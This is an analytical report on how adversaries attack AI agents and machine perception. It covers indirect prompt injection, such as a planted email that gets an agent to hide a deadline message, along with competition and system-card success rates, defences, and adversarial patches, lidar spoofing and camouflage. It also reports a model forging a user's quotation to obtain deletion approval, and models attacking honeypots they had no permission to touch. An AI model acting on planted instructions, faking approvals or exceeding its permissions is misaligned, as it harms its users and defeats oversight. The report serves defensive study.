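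A defence ministry can't publish a weapon's software and invite strangers to attack it. It can pay vetted outsiders or use a red team, an independent group that attacks its own side's system to find weaknesses, but fewer people will look for flaws than in a popular commercial product. The lack of practice in peacetime is a bigger handicap, because a weapon in a depot may not face a real opponent until war starts, whereas spam filters face real opponents every day.

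Armed forces can tolerate some losses but not others. A commander can send ten cheap drones in the hope that three get through, much as a bank budgets for fraud. But nobody can reverse an attack on bystanders or friendly troops the way a bank can refund a customer, so an error rate that is acceptable in a spam filter may be intolerable in a system that selects targets.

### The pressure in late 2026

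In autumn 2026, attackers increasingly handed their work to AI agents, which reduced the work needed to develop and attempt attacks. Johnson reports that in one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, a hacker gave an AI agent only basic instructions, and the agent found a weakness and exploited it within 90 minutes.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). It described the trend on 24 November in a post called *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026). Attackers were using software that directs an AI model through the stages of an attack, originally built for red teams. The agency found these tools quicker and more thorough than people working without them, and cheap to run at scale. They exploited no new kinds of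 weakness and were noisy enough for defenders to detect easily. The NCSC thought good security practice could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

The NCSC based its account on incidents that organisations reported, and it gives no number of attacks. The rise also seems to have become clear only gradually. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) wrote in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software makers were fixing far more flaws than before, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in attacks exploiting them.

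Japan's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, recorded 166 reports of data leaks through unauthorised access in April, 303 in September and 830 in the first 16 days of October. The daily rate in October was about five times that of September. These figures come from the regulator's summary of recent data leaks, *最近の不正アクセスによる個人データの漏えい等の傾向* (2026).

Those 830 reports do not represent 830 separate attacks, because when one company handles data for another, both may report the same leak. A single attack on a shared service can therefore produce many reports. The figures are preliminary and leave out reports made through other ministries, including those from finance and telecommunications companies. The regulator's table doesn't mention AI. *Double Trouble* (2026), Nippon.com's account of the figures, says that many of the leaks "are thought" to involve AI tools,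 but does not give a percentage. The Japanese figures are good evidence that reported leaks surged, but they do little to show why.

On 5 December the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued its own warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026). An executive order directs US agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Skinner, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, 2026). The FBI said AI-enabled campaigns had hit several critical infrastructure sectors around the world since at least October. It listed typical behaviour, such as very fast decisions and rapid changes to failed requests. The notice establishes that such campaigns were happening, but includes no count of them or comparison with earlier months.

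A Reuters survey of 16 security companies also found increases in breaches of 30% to 100%, according to *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity* (Kobie, 2026). These companies sell protection and saw only their own share of the market, but the official reports also show an increase. Attacks very probably rose, and AI probably contributed, although none of these sources measures how much of the rise it caused.

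Faster attacks give defenders less time to respond. The FBI advised organisations to let their systems cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, and to have people review these actions afterwards. This would make the defence more autonomous, and an opponent might then trick it into shutting down healthy machines, much as a jammer can send a drone home. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, had warned in September that defenders could not yet use AI as freely as attackers. A defender's agent does real harm if it wrongly isolates a hospital's computers even once, while an attacker's agent can fail many times with little consequence.

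## What happens when autonomous software reads content written by an adversary?

Businesses now give AI agents access to email, web browsers and internal software, and let them finish tasks with little supervision. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin et al., 2026) cites a survey in which 62% of organisations were experimenting with such agents. These autonomous systems work on the networks where opponents are most common. For example, an agent that sorts a company's inbox has to read whatever strangers send.

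Attackers typically target these agents with prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the text the agents read. The security company Check Point's detections of such text rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed, according to SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026). Better detection may explain some of the increase, but attackers are clearly trying the method.

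### How prompt injection works

An agent is built around a language model, which reads a sequence of text and writes what comes next. The agent's software assembles that sequence from the operator's standing rules, the user's request and anything the agent has fetched, such as an email or a web page. The model then writes either an answer or a command, such as one to open a message. The software carries out the command, adds the result to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this cycle until the task is finished.

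A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, as a single sequence of text. An ordinary email program displays a message without following any instructions in it, but a language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. Labels in the sequence show where each piece of text came from, and developers train models to give outside text less authority, but models learn this behaviour imperfectly and sometimes get it wrong.

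In one scenario that Dziemian and colleagues tested, a user asks an agent to check for urgent emails. The inbox contains a fake marketing email in which the attacker instructs the agent to mark a different message, about a critical deadline, as read and leave it out of the summary. If the attack works, the agent does both and gives the user a summary that looks normal. The attacker has not broken into any computer, and the agent has used only the permissions it needed for its job.

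Security researchers call this an indirect attack because the hostile text arrives in material from a third party. In a direct attack, the user tries to override the operator's rules. Indirect attacks are harder to stop, probably because an agent has to take outside material seriously to be useful. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones.

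Ariel Fogel, a researcher with the software security organisation OWASP, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" in June 2026 (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*). OpenAI had conceded in December 2025 that it might never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

### Success rates in public competitions

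Public competitions provide good evidence because participants invent new attacks as they go. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Indirect attacks had an average success rate of 27.1%, compared with 5.7% for direct ones. The gap was widest when attackers tried to make the agent take a prohibited action (36.8% against 4.2%). Only about 3.4% of all attempts succeeded, which is below both averages, so the averages were evidently calculated on a different base.

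Dziemian and colleagues ran a later competition with 464 participants, 13 models and 41 scenarios. The agents used business tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave no hint of it. Participants made about 272,000 attempts, and 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even against Opus 4.5, at least one attack succeeded in 13 of the 37 scenarios included in the final count.

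Unlike most criminals, the participants could see the conversation before they wrote the hostile text, and they knew exactly which action they had to trigger. The researchers therefore treat the participants' success rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. However, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants had not run out of ideas when the competition ended.

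Attacks that beat Opus 4.5, the strongest model, often worked on the others too. When researchers replayed 44 of these attacks, the success rate on each of the other models was between 44% and 81%. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a weaker model from Alibaba, worked on Opus 4.5. One participant's template, with small changes in wording, succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models, so an attacker can reuse one text against many companies' agents.

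Attacks that rarely succeed can still cause regular losses. Suppose an agent reads 1,000 outside messages a day and ten of them are hostile. If 0.5% of the hostile messages succeed, an attack would get through about once every 20 days. Sending the messages costs the attacker almost nothing, as with the fake invoices discussed earlier.

Researchers also use fixed benchmarks such as AgentDojo, which pairs a user's task with an attacker's task and automatically checks whether the agent has completed each. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) describes a contest on AgentDojo in which people attacked ten models and five defences. A participant's attack counted as successful only if the agent completed both tasks, whereas an automated attack needed only the attacker's task, so their success rates are not comparable. Fixed attacks go out of date, and Dziemian and colleagues note that adaptive attacks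 can easily beat defences once reported to have an attack success rate of zero.

### Repeated attempts

If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If attempts were independent, the 4.7% rate would rise to 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. The real figures are lower because attacks succeed quickly in some scenarios but still fail after 100 attempts in others, so the average tells an owner little about a particular task.

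Results also depend on what the agent is doing. VentureBeat reports that in tests published in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through a graphical interface, the first attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th, the success rate had reached 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

### Rates in the September 2026 system cards

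AI companies publish test results for new models in documents called system cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 gives results with and without extra safeguards. One safeguard is software that inspects incoming text for hidden instructions before the model acts on it. In the browser test, a second program also blocked dangerous actions.

| Task | Attempts per scenario | Successful attempts, no extra safeguards | Successful attempts, with safeguards | Scenarios breached, with safeguards |
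|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier attacker | 200 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger attacker | 200 | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer | 200 | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Browsing | 10 | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

The attackers in the coding tests were automated programs from Gray Swan, the security company that ran the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues. Gray Swan trained the stronger program for longer and on more varied attacks, and its success rate was six times as high against the same model in the same scenarios. Both programs had practised on the test scenarios against earlier Claude models, which Anthropic considers more generous to the attacker than real conditions. For the browser test, Anthropic reused attacks developed against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so the zero in the table doesn't cover attacks designed for Fable 5.1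 and its safeguards.

Almost all the successful coding attacks occurred after a safety feature switched models. When a request appears to involve hacking, Anthropic's software sends it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead of Fable 5.1. With the stronger attacker, about 64% of requests went to Opus 4.8, and every successful attack was among them. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered led to a successful attack. That is encouraging, but Fable 5.1 may have faced easier attacks, because the software had already diverted the requests that looked most dangerous. An adversary could also try to trigger the switch on purpose.

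Gray Swan also runs a fixed benchmark of about 1,800 attacks from its competitions. Given 15 attempts per scenario, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on nearly the same set. The companies tested with different safeguards, so their results are only roughly comparable. Results also depend on the benchmark version. The attack success rate against Claude Opus 5 was 2.0% in an earlier version and 4.8% in the September version, for which Anthropic added nine scenarios and 670 attacks to its report.

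In OpenAI's internal tests, the success rate of indirect attacks fell from 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 0.21% for Astra. OpenAI generated these attacks with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it also used to train Astra. Gray Swan's figure of 8.5% is therefore a better guide to how well Astra resists unfamiliar attacks, though it covers 15 attempts instead of one.

Models improved between late 2025 and September 2026, but the lowest attack success rates apply only to the attacks used in each test. *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026) reports that two outside researchers achieved success rates of 60% to 80% against Anthropic's coding agent with its safeguards on.

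### Written signs and robots

Some experimental robots decide what to do using vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. Text in the camera's view can act as an instruction to these robots. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) used misleading signs to take over the decisions of such systems. They tested the attack on a drone making an emergency landing, a self-driving car, a system tracking objects from the air and a real robotic vehicle. A search program looked for effective wording, and a second AI model used the results to generate the signs.

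These signs work through the meaning of their words, so people can read them too, whereas an adversarial patch uses a pattern that exploits the way a vision model processes an image. A vision system that only detects and labels objects may misread a sign, but it cannot follow instructions written on it. Developers want vision-language models in robots because the models can use common sense in situations that the training data did not cover, but the same ability to interpret language makes the signs effective.

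Hostile text can also reach a robot through transcribed speech, web pages, the robot's own stored memory and messages from other agents (*AuthGuard-R*, 2026). *AuthGuard-R* also cites research on false but plausible warnings that keep a robot stopped or distracted. A robot that ignored all warnings would avoid this attack, but it would also miss real ones, such as a warning about a collapsed road. *AuthGuard-R* recommends a threat model in which the attacker may fully control the planning model and the outside material it reads. Under that assumption, checks on the robot's actions have to come from something other than the planning model.

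### What defences cost in usefulness

Filters and better training make attacks succeed less often, but some still work. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that limit what an agent can do and keep untrusted text out of decisions about what it does next. In a strict version, one model plans the task from the user's request alone, before any outside material arrives. A second model reads that material but can return only specific items, such as a date or an invoice total. Hostile text then can't add a step to the plan, though it can still supply a false total.

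This separation prevents the agent from changing course because of something it reads. The agent could extract the total from an invoice, but it could not follow a customer's emailed request or try a different repair after an unexpected error message. People often want an agent for those tasks. The separation therefore has little effect on routine form-filling but greatly limits open-ended work.

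Limiting permissions reduces the damage from a successful attack. In *Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them*, Mikhalev (2026) tested agents that sort error reports from Cypress, a tool for testing websites. A customer's note ended up in an error report, which the agent then read. One of three openly available models acted on the planted text in 156 of 165 runs, but the restrictions around the agent held.

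An agent with fewer permissions can do less for its owner. If it can't send email, it can't leak secrets by email, but someone else has to send the replies. Restrictions also help little when the harmful action is part of the agent's job. An assistant that sorts email needs permission to mark messages as read, which is all the attacker needed in the missed-deadline scenario.

A third defence is to make the agent ask the user before it takes a consequential step. OpenAI tested a written policy on when its models should ask for approval, such as before a purchase. In simulated office work, the policy cut GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of unintended outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0%, and its rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4%. GPT-6 Astra started with a lower overall rate, which fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, while its rate of data leaks rose slightly, from 4.3% to 4.5%. OpenAI designed these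 tasks to provoke mistakes, with ambiguous instructions and similar-looking files, so the figures don't directly measure how well the policy stops prompt injection.

Each request for approval also takes up the user's time. An assistant that asks before every email saves little work, and a user who sees dozens of requests a day may start approving requests without reading them. The company can have the assistant ask only about large payments and deletions, but then smaller harmful actions go ahead unchecked.

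An attacker may also avoid triggering a request for approval. SmarterArticles describes an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs in which a malicious add-on changed how an agent used a WhatsApp tool that the user had already approved. The agent sent the user's message history to the attacker without needing new permission.

Even without an attacker, an agent can defeat a badly designed approval step. Anthropic's monitoring found a case in which Fable 5.1 needed explicit permission to delete something and supplied a quotation that the user had never written. Anthropic saw this kind of behaviour in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, but the case is still a good reason to collect approval through a separate channel, such as a button that the agent cannot press.

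### Deceiving AI attackers

The AI agents behind many of the autumn's network attacks also have to read what they find, so defenders can plant material for them. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) presents Mantis, a defensive program that places prompt injections in a system's responses to an attacking agent. The researchers expect the added unpredictability to make automated attacks more expensive and harder to run at scale. Attackers might then have to put people back in charge, which would slow them down somewhat.

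Network defenders used deception long before AI agents existed. Sant-Miller recalls in *Counter SI Defeats SI Adversaries* that in 1986 Clifford Stoll kept an intruder connected to the network at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory by planting a directory of invented defence documents. Defenders later began setting up honeypots, which are decoy computers or services that honest users have no reason to touch. They also plant false passwords and watch for anyone who tries to use them.

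The consulting firm Booz Allen tested deceptive network defenses, such as traps, against attacking AI agents. It gave each agent two hours on a test network and measured whether the agent gained access, compromised the system or stole data. The best combination of traps and automatic responses reduced the agents' success by more than 95% compared with a network without deception. Traps designed to disrupt the agents' reasoning affected more than two-thirds of their decisions.

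The vendor ran this test itself, and the article that reports it advertises a product based on the methods. Sant-Miller doesn't give the number of runs, name the models, or describe a test against attackers who knew about the traps. The result makes it plausible that deception can disrupt current AI attackers, but the 95% figure may not hold on a real network or against a prepared opponent.

Planted instructions will probably lose their effect as models improve. The Mantis researchers acknowledge that their defence depends on whether an attacker can modify the model to avoid prompt injection. A test by OpenAI suggests that newer models can already resist such instructions much better. The company put agents in an environment with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as requests for private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed them in 52% of runs. GPT-6 Astra found the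 board almost every time but never took the harmful actions.

The training that protects honest users' agents can also protect an attacker's agent. Attackers who use weaker models will stay vulnerable for longer, and Dziemian and colleagues found that openly available models were generally less robust, but defenders can't count on attackers to choose those models.

False passwords and decoy services should stay effective longer than hostile instructions because they don't require the model to obey them. Suppose a network contains one real password and 19 false ones, and using a false one raises an alarm. An attacker that can't tell them apart has a 5% chance of choosing the real one first, even if it knows that most are false. If it learns to rule out 17 of the false ones, its chance rises to about 33%. The defender then has to make more convincing decoys, and the attacker has to spend time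 checking each password, which gives the defender more chances to notice the intrusion.

OpenAI also tested whether its models would attack honeypots while working on very hard hacking exercises. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on them 55.4% of the time, and Astra never did. The test measured whether the models would leave alone systems they had no permission to attack, a restraint that a criminal would want an agent to lack. It doesn't show that Astra can recognise decoys.

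Defenders also have to keep their own agents away from the traps. A company's AI assistant may search the same servers as an intruder, and a planted instruction could mislead it just as easily. A list of decoys for the company's agents to avoid would solve the problem, but an intruder who found the list could avoid the decoys too.

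## How can an adversary deceive machine perception?

Deception has two old forms, hiding something real and showing something false, such as false passwords that a defender plants on a network. In a 1982 article, *Towards a General Theory of Deception*, the scholar Barton Whaley divided each form into three categories. EUvsDisinfo, a European Union project against disinformation, still uses all six. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Are We Deceiving Anyone* (1989) explains how a military planner applies them. The planner decides what the enemy should believe, then what to hide and what to show in its place. The false picture has to be credible, simple, consistent and verifiable from other sources.

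A detector is a program that finds and labels objects in sensor data. It misses a target when hiding succeeds and raises a false alarm when showing succeeds. The examples in the table are illustrative.

| Whaley's category | Example | Detector's error |
|---|---|---|
| Masking (hides) | A net makes a tank look like undergrowth | Missed target |
| Repackaging (hides) | A canvas frame makes a tank look like a lorry | Missed target, wrong label |
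| Dazzling (hides) | A bold pattern breaks up the tank's outline | Missed or uncertain target |
| Mimicking (shows) | A lorry with a plywood turret resembles a tank | False alarm |
| Inventing (shows) | Laser pulses create an object that isn't there | False alarm |
| Decoying (shows) | A dummy convoy draws attention to the wrong road | False alarm, and perhaps a missed target elsewhere |

Computer scientists use the same basic division. *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes hiding attacks and appearing attacks, and *DetectorGuard* (2021) equates hiding attacks with false negatives, the statistical term for misses.

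An opponent gains by hiding real objects and deploying decoys at the same time. A detector usually gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Suppose camouflage nets lower the scores of 100 real tanks from 0.9 to 0.4, and 100 dummy tanks score 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports every dummy and no real tanks. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 makes it report the real tanks too, but half of its 200 reports are false. Raising the threshold to 0.7 excludes the dummies, but the detector still misses every real tank.

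### Small changes that add up

Hiding a tank from a person takes a net or a shed. Hiding it from a learned model can take much less, and the simplest kind of model shows why. A linear model scores an image by multiplying the brightness of each pixel by a weight and adding up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Here x₁ to xₙ are the pixel values, from 0 for black to 1 for white. The weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b come from training. The model reports a tank if the score is above zero.

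Suppose an attacker can change each pixel by at most e. To hide the tank, the attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight and brightens every pixel with a negative one. All the changes then push the score down, and the largest possible shift is

e × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

If an image has 10,000 pixels, the mean absolute weight is 0.02 and each pixel changes by e = 0.03, the score shifts by 0.03 × 10,000 × 0.02 = 6. An average pixel contributes 0.0006 of that. In a common type of linear model, a fall in the score from +3 to −3 lowers the estimated probability of a tank from 95% to 5%.

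Random noise of the same size does little, because its effects mostly cancel out. If every weight has a size of 0.02 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.03 at random, the typical shift is about 0.06, a hundredth of the shift an attacker causes.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave this explanation and tested it on a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. With e = 0.25, the model's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. An e of 0.25 is large, but people could still read the digits because the originals were almost pure black and white.

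The score of a deep neural network isn't a simple weighted sum, but for small changes to a particular image it often behaves roughly like one. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to find a damaging change in a single step, which in the notation of the first section is

d = e × sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

The gradient ∇ₓ L(f(x), y) has one number for each pixel, which gives how fast the loss L rises as that pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only each number's plus or minus sign, so the attacker moves every pixel by e in the direction that raises the loss. Developers already calculate similar gradients to train networks, so the step takes little computation. On handwritten digits, this attack made one network misclassify 89.4% of images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. An attacker who wants a particular wrong label instead moves the pixels to lower the loss for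 that label, usually in many small steps.

The linear explanation is incomplete. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks were less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions, which contradicts the explanation's underlying assumption. The formula still reliably finds errors, but the weighted sum only roughly explains why deep networks make them.

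### Transfer between models

Keeping a model secret prevents an attacker from calculating its gradient, but the attacker can still calculate the change on a different model and use the altered image against the target. Goodfellow and colleagues offered two reasons why this works. Changes that fool a model occupy broad regions rather than isolated points, so a change needs only roughly the right direction. Models trained for the same task also tend to learn similar weights, so they are vulnerable to changes in similar directions.

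To test whether similar weights explain why models make the same errors, researchers attacked a deep network and gave the same altered digits to two simpler models. When the deep network and a nearly linear model were both wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. The other model, which had a very different design, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of the cases where both were wrong. Choosing at random among the nine wrong digits would produce about 11% agreement. Similar weights therefore explain many of the shared errors, but not all.

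Transferred attacks also work on large commercial models that describe images. In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) altered 1,000 images so that models would describe each as a different image chosen by the attacker. They calculated the changes on five openly available models and changed no colour value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. The attack succeeded 75.0% of the time on six commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, compared with 58.9% for the best earlier method. In August 2026, it succeeded 66.7% of the time on five newer models.

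Newer models are not consistently safer. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) reports that small models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series resisted transferred attacks better than those in the GPT-4.1 series. In the tests by Jia and colleagues, the attack success rate fell from 69.6% on GPT-5.5 to 61.4% on GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose from 77.6% on Gemini 3.5 Flash to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash. Cleaning up the image before the model processed it helped only partly. In a smaller test, JPEG compression cut the average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and the best of six such methods cut it to 58.7%.

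These attackers supplied their images as digital files. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), researchers uploaded an altered picture of a panda through the ordinary web pages of three commercial models, and all three described a dog. Software that sorts pictures from the internet faces this threat directly. A drone takes its own pictures, so an opponent who can't break into it has to alter the scene it photographs.

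### From pixels to objects

Real objects are harder to alter effectively than image files. The camera moves, the light changes, printers get colours slightly wrong, and the camera may not pick up a very faint pattern. The attacker can paint the object but usually can't change everything behind it.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with this by designing one pattern for many views. Their program repeatedly simulated the object at different angles, distances and light levels, and adjusted the pattern to raise the average score of the wrong label:

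maximise E[ log P(target label | t(x′)) ]

Here x′ is the altered object's surface, t is one simulated way of viewing it, and E is the average over those views. The researchers 3D-printed a turtle with such a surface pattern and photographed it 100 times. A standard classifier labelled it a rifle in 82% of the photographs and a turtle in 2%. A baseball designed to be classified as an espresso was labelled that way in 59%. Fooling the classifier across a wider range of views generally required a more visible pattern.

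*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov et al., 2017) reports that black and white stickers on a stop sign made a classifier read it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all the laboratory images and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. The conditions favoured the attacker. The researchers had full access to the model, which classified only 17 kinds of sign, and the car went no faster than 20 mph. They also cropped each image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped less precisely, the success rate fell to about 70%.

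A classifier labels a cropped image, but a detector has to find the sign in the whole scene. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that adversarial stickers on stop signs failed against detectors. The next year, however, Zhao and colleagues reported attack success rates of up to 92.4% against two popular detectors at distances of 1 to 25 metres.

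Adversarial patches made attacks easier to reuse. *Adversarial Patch* (2017) presents a printed sticker that works in almost any scene, so the attacker doesn't need to know what else the camera will see. With the sticker on a table, a classifier reported a toaster with 99% confidence. Thys and colleagues used a patch to hide people from detectors, according to *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026). In *Making an Invisibility Cloak* (2019), Wu, Lim and colleagues tested patterns on posters and clothes. A patch can sometimes hide an object without touching it. An attacker who can reach the camera can instead put the pattern on the lens, using an inconspicuous dotted sticker like the one described in *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019).

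Commercial products can be much harder to fool. Most of the attacks that Wang and colleagues tried on car sign readers failed. A likely reason, they found, is that these cars remember a detected sign until they have passed it. A hiding attack therefore has to work every time the car might detect the sign, while an appearing attack has to work only once. If the car has n independent chances to detect a sign and the attack works on each with probability p, a hiding attack succeeds overall with probability pⁿ. An appearing attack succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, the same formula as for repeated prompt injections.

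A hiding attack that works 90% of the time has only a 12% chance of working all 20 times in 20 tries, while an appearing attack that works just 10% of the time has an 88% chance of working at least once. These figures assume that the tries are independent. Successive camera frames are similar, so the real gap may be smaller, but it is still large enough to change how we should judge published attacks. When Wang and colleagues allowed for the cars' memory, some hiding attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. A weapon with a similar memory would be hard to hide from but easy to distract with dummies.

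### Thermal cameras and lidar

*AdvDyn* (2026) explains that a printed pattern has little effect on a thermal camera, because the camera measures the heat an object gives off, not its colour. To attack systems that combine thermal and ordinary cameras, Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made the shirt and trousers described in *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*. They divided the cloth into 25-millimetre squares and either printed each square or covered it with thin aluminium film. The print misleads the ordinary camera, and the contrast between the film and the warm cloth misleads the thermal one.

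The clothing hid its wearer 99.6% of the time in simulation and 71.0% in physical tests, averaged over four ways of combining the two cameras. Earlier patches typically worked only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, but this clothing was designed to work from all sides. The researchers had full access to their main target detectors, and counted a person as hidden if the detector's confidence was below 0.6. A system's owner could lower that threshold and accept more false alarms. *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems* (2025) describes clothing that the wearer can switch on. It reduced both detectors' confidence from about 0.85 to below 0.4, so a threshold of 0.5 would still have missed the wearer.

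Attackers can also make false objects appear in a lidar scan by firing laser pulses that the sensor mistakes for reflections, or make real objects disappear by interfering with their reflections. According to *SLAMSpoof*, the best equipment can control 99% of the points in an 83-degree slice of a scan, or erase nearly all the points in an 80-degree slice.

*ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse et al., 2026) simulated the two attacks on recorded drives and tested nine perception models. The models that did best on ordinary benchmarks tended to find more of the cars the attacker had tried to erase, but they were also more likely to report cars that didn't exist. *ATLAS* traced these false detections to a common training method, in which developers copy recorded objects and paste them into other scenes. This probably teaches a model to accept a car-shaped cluster of points wherever it appears. The test covered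 only perception models, so it doesn't show how often a complete vehicle would brake or crash.

*Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) shows that an attacker can use ordinary mirrors instead of a laser to redirect lidar pulses, hiding real objects and creating false ones. A car can check its lidar against its camera, which will not show the false object. But the two sensors also disagree when there is no attack, such as in darkness, so the car may brake hard to be safe. The attacker can therefore stop the car even though the deception does not meet the Naval Institute's requirement that other sources confirm it.

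### Coverings, smoke and dummies

Even cruder tools than a mirror can deceive a model because of what it learns. Its developers show it many labelled pictures of tanks, and it learns which shapes and textures usually go with the label, but not that a tank is a heavy armoured vehicle with a crew and a gun. Goodfellow and colleagues compared such models to "a Potemkin village", a convincing façade, because they work well on ordinary data but fail on unusual inputs.

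Suppose a detector adds 3 points for a turret, 2 for tracks and 2 for a gun barrel, and reports a tank at 5 points or more. A tarpaulin over the turret reduces a real tank to 4 points, and the detector misses it. A plywood dummy with all three features scores 7, so the detector reports a tank. Real detectors learn thousands of less obvious features, but an opponent can remove or imitate those too, often without knowing which ones matter.

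Odd posture exploits the same weakness. If nearly all the people in the training pictures are standing or walking, a person who crawls or curls up may score too low to be detected. All the information is in the image, but the combination is unfamiliar. Smoke instead stops the information from reaching the camera, so better training can't fully restore it. Some smoke blocks visible light but lets heat through, so the opponent has to know which sensor to defeat.

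Gilmer and colleagues collected cases in which people had fooled a phone app that decides whether a picture shows a hot dog. The successful pictures included a dachshund in a hot dog costume, a granola bar, and a traffic cone. These people presumably knew nothing about the model and had no special training. Gilmer and colleagues also cite research in which moving one object around in the background occasionally made a detector miss or mislabel other objects.

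These examples show that errors are easy to find, but they don't show that a particular net or dummy will fool a particular weapon. A soldier under a tarpaulin can't see the output of the enemy's detector and can't try again with a different tarpaulin.

### Does an attack have to be invisible?

Most of the mathematics above assumes that the attacker can make only small changes. Gilmer and colleagues thought real attackers rarely face this restriction. They sorted attacks by what the attacker has to preserve and looked for a realistic example of each type.

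| What the attacker has to preserve | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given input | No compelling case found |
| The content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| An unsuspicious appearance | A banned person passing face-recognition cameras while guards watch |
| A working payload | Sending spam or malicious software |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone |

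Someone streaming a pirated boxing match can put an odd border around the picture because viewers don't mind it. A driver avoiding speed cameras can make a number plate unreadable with simulated mud, which works even if a person reviews the photograph. Both attackers have far more freedom than a limit of 0.03 per pixel allows.

Resistance to small changes may be weak evidence of resistance to other attacks. Gilmer and colleagues tested the strongest defence then known for handwritten digits, which Mądry and colleagues had designed to withstand small changes. When Gilmer's team altered only the background and left the digit readable, the defended model got every image wrong. They also drew a line across each digit at a random angle, and typically needed six tries to cause an error. Some defences also make more mistakes on unaltered images, which helps an attacker who tries ordinary inputs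 until one fails.

Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument. In his view, the number of errors matters less than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against other models. Calculated changes often meet all three conditions, and the 2026 results on commercial models strengthen his point. Gilmer and colleagues also accepted that a subtle attack can go unnoticed for longer and is easier to deny.

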